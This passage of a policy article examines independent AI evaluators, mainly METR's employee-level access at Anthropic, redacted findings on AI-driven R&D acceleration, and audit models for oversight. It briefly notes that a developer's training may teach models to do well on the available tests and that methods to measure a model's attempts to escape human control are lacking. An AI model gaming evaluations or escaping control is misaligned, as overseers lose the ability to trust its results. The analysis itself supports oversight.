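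METR needs good relationships with developers, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR was unusually open in admitting that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This is the clearest example in AI of how a reviewer can feel pressure even if no one applies it. The admission also makes METR more believable, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to make it.

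It is hard to trace any change at OpenAI to the outside report. OpenAI had announced a pause in some of its training before METR published on 26 August, and the investigators had no role in planning the fixes. The clearest effects were that the public got a detailed account that OpenAI had not written alone, and other developers got a precedent for letting investigators in.

### METR moves into Anthropic

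Amodei's September essay asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that its own risk assessors use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

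Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels:

- At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.
- METR, alone at the top level, has close to an employee's access and can publish without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

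These terms are much better than earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August report for METR using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers had to trust that the reviewers had not softened anything in advance because of the veto.

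Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company wants from an evaluator, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard well. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also lists as an evaluator, is a more doubtful case. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business to help Accenture's clients use Claude, which gives Accenture an obvious financial reason not to find Claude dangerous.

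METR published its most important work on Anthropic in November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out that it came from an older agreement, not the new scheme. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One measure based on benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. An outsider would need to see the rest of the evidence to judge which number to believe.

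In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

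McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are probably true, but almost any good evidence about what is speeding up AI research would also help a competitor. The same argument could therefore keep the public from ever checking the claim that matters most to Anthropic's call for a slowdown.

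The new terms may not solve this, because a detail about training methods might count as information about how models are built, and Anthropic could then remove it again. METR could at least object in public.

### What access revealed anyway

Even with the redactions, METR learned details about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that nobody without its access could have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought AI might plausibly have exceeded that level (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

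The public statement was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the figure was still some way below 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", Scripps News reports.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, which had access to private data, judged the threshold question more strictly than Anthropic had, and published its view while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is strong evidence against the view that METR serves only to improve Anthropic's image.

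Critics of the new scheme mostly worry that it is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

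Even a larger team would have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a developer's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the available tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because there are no agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's books. Writing in a personal capacity, she wants the evidence itself to be public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that her colleagues had found most useful.

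### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the reviewer

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The scheme gives outside groups similar access but not similar power. In several ways it is closer to a financial audit, and in others it is weaker than both bank supervision and an audit.

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Audit of a listed US company | US bank examiners |
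|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires the review? | Nobody with legal power to enforce it | The law | The law |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic | Independent directors on the company's audit committee | A government agency |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, while Anthropic provides tokens and office space | The company | The agency, often from fees that banks must pay |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | Presumably Anthropic | The audit committee, and the company must disclose the change | Only the agency |
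| What does the public see? | METR's report, with some redactions | The auditor's opinion | Very little, because most findings are confidential |
| Can the reviewer force a change? | No | No, but a bad opinion can frighten investors and lenders | The agency can issue orders and fines |

Taking no fee gives METR one clear advantage over an auditor. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, had earned about $52 million from Enron the previous year, roughly half of it for consulting. Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI evaluation has no such board yet, so only readers check the work of METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

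The best evidence on how to choose and pay a reviewer comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

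Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of a model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. But the reforms removed the auditor's reason to please the factory rather than relying on more honest auditors, and developers could copy them without waiting for better science.

Some proposals for AI regulation would still give outside groups some reason to go easy on developers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the goals, audit the regulators and make rules for competition among them. Competition could encourage better ways of testing, but companies would tend to choose the most lenient regulator the government allows. Clark works at Anthropic, which is a reason to ask who would choose the regulators but not to reject the idea. Ball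 would also let several private bodies compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Both plans depend heavily on whether officials know enough to notice when a regulator has become too friendly with the companies it oversees.

A company cannot choose or dismiss its government inspectors, but government inspection can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its examiners had identified serious weaknesses, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them. The findings were also secret, so depositors could not react to them. METR can at least warn the public, though it cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

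The two approaches could work together. Every large developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to assign evaluators, who would have the same right to publish as METR. A permanent team of 30 for each developer, at $500,000 a person, would cost $15 million a year per developer, or about 0.02% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue. Recruiting the evaluators would be much harder than funding them. Six developers would need 180 people who understood frontier models well enough to challenge those building them, and the developers would be trying to hire the same people.
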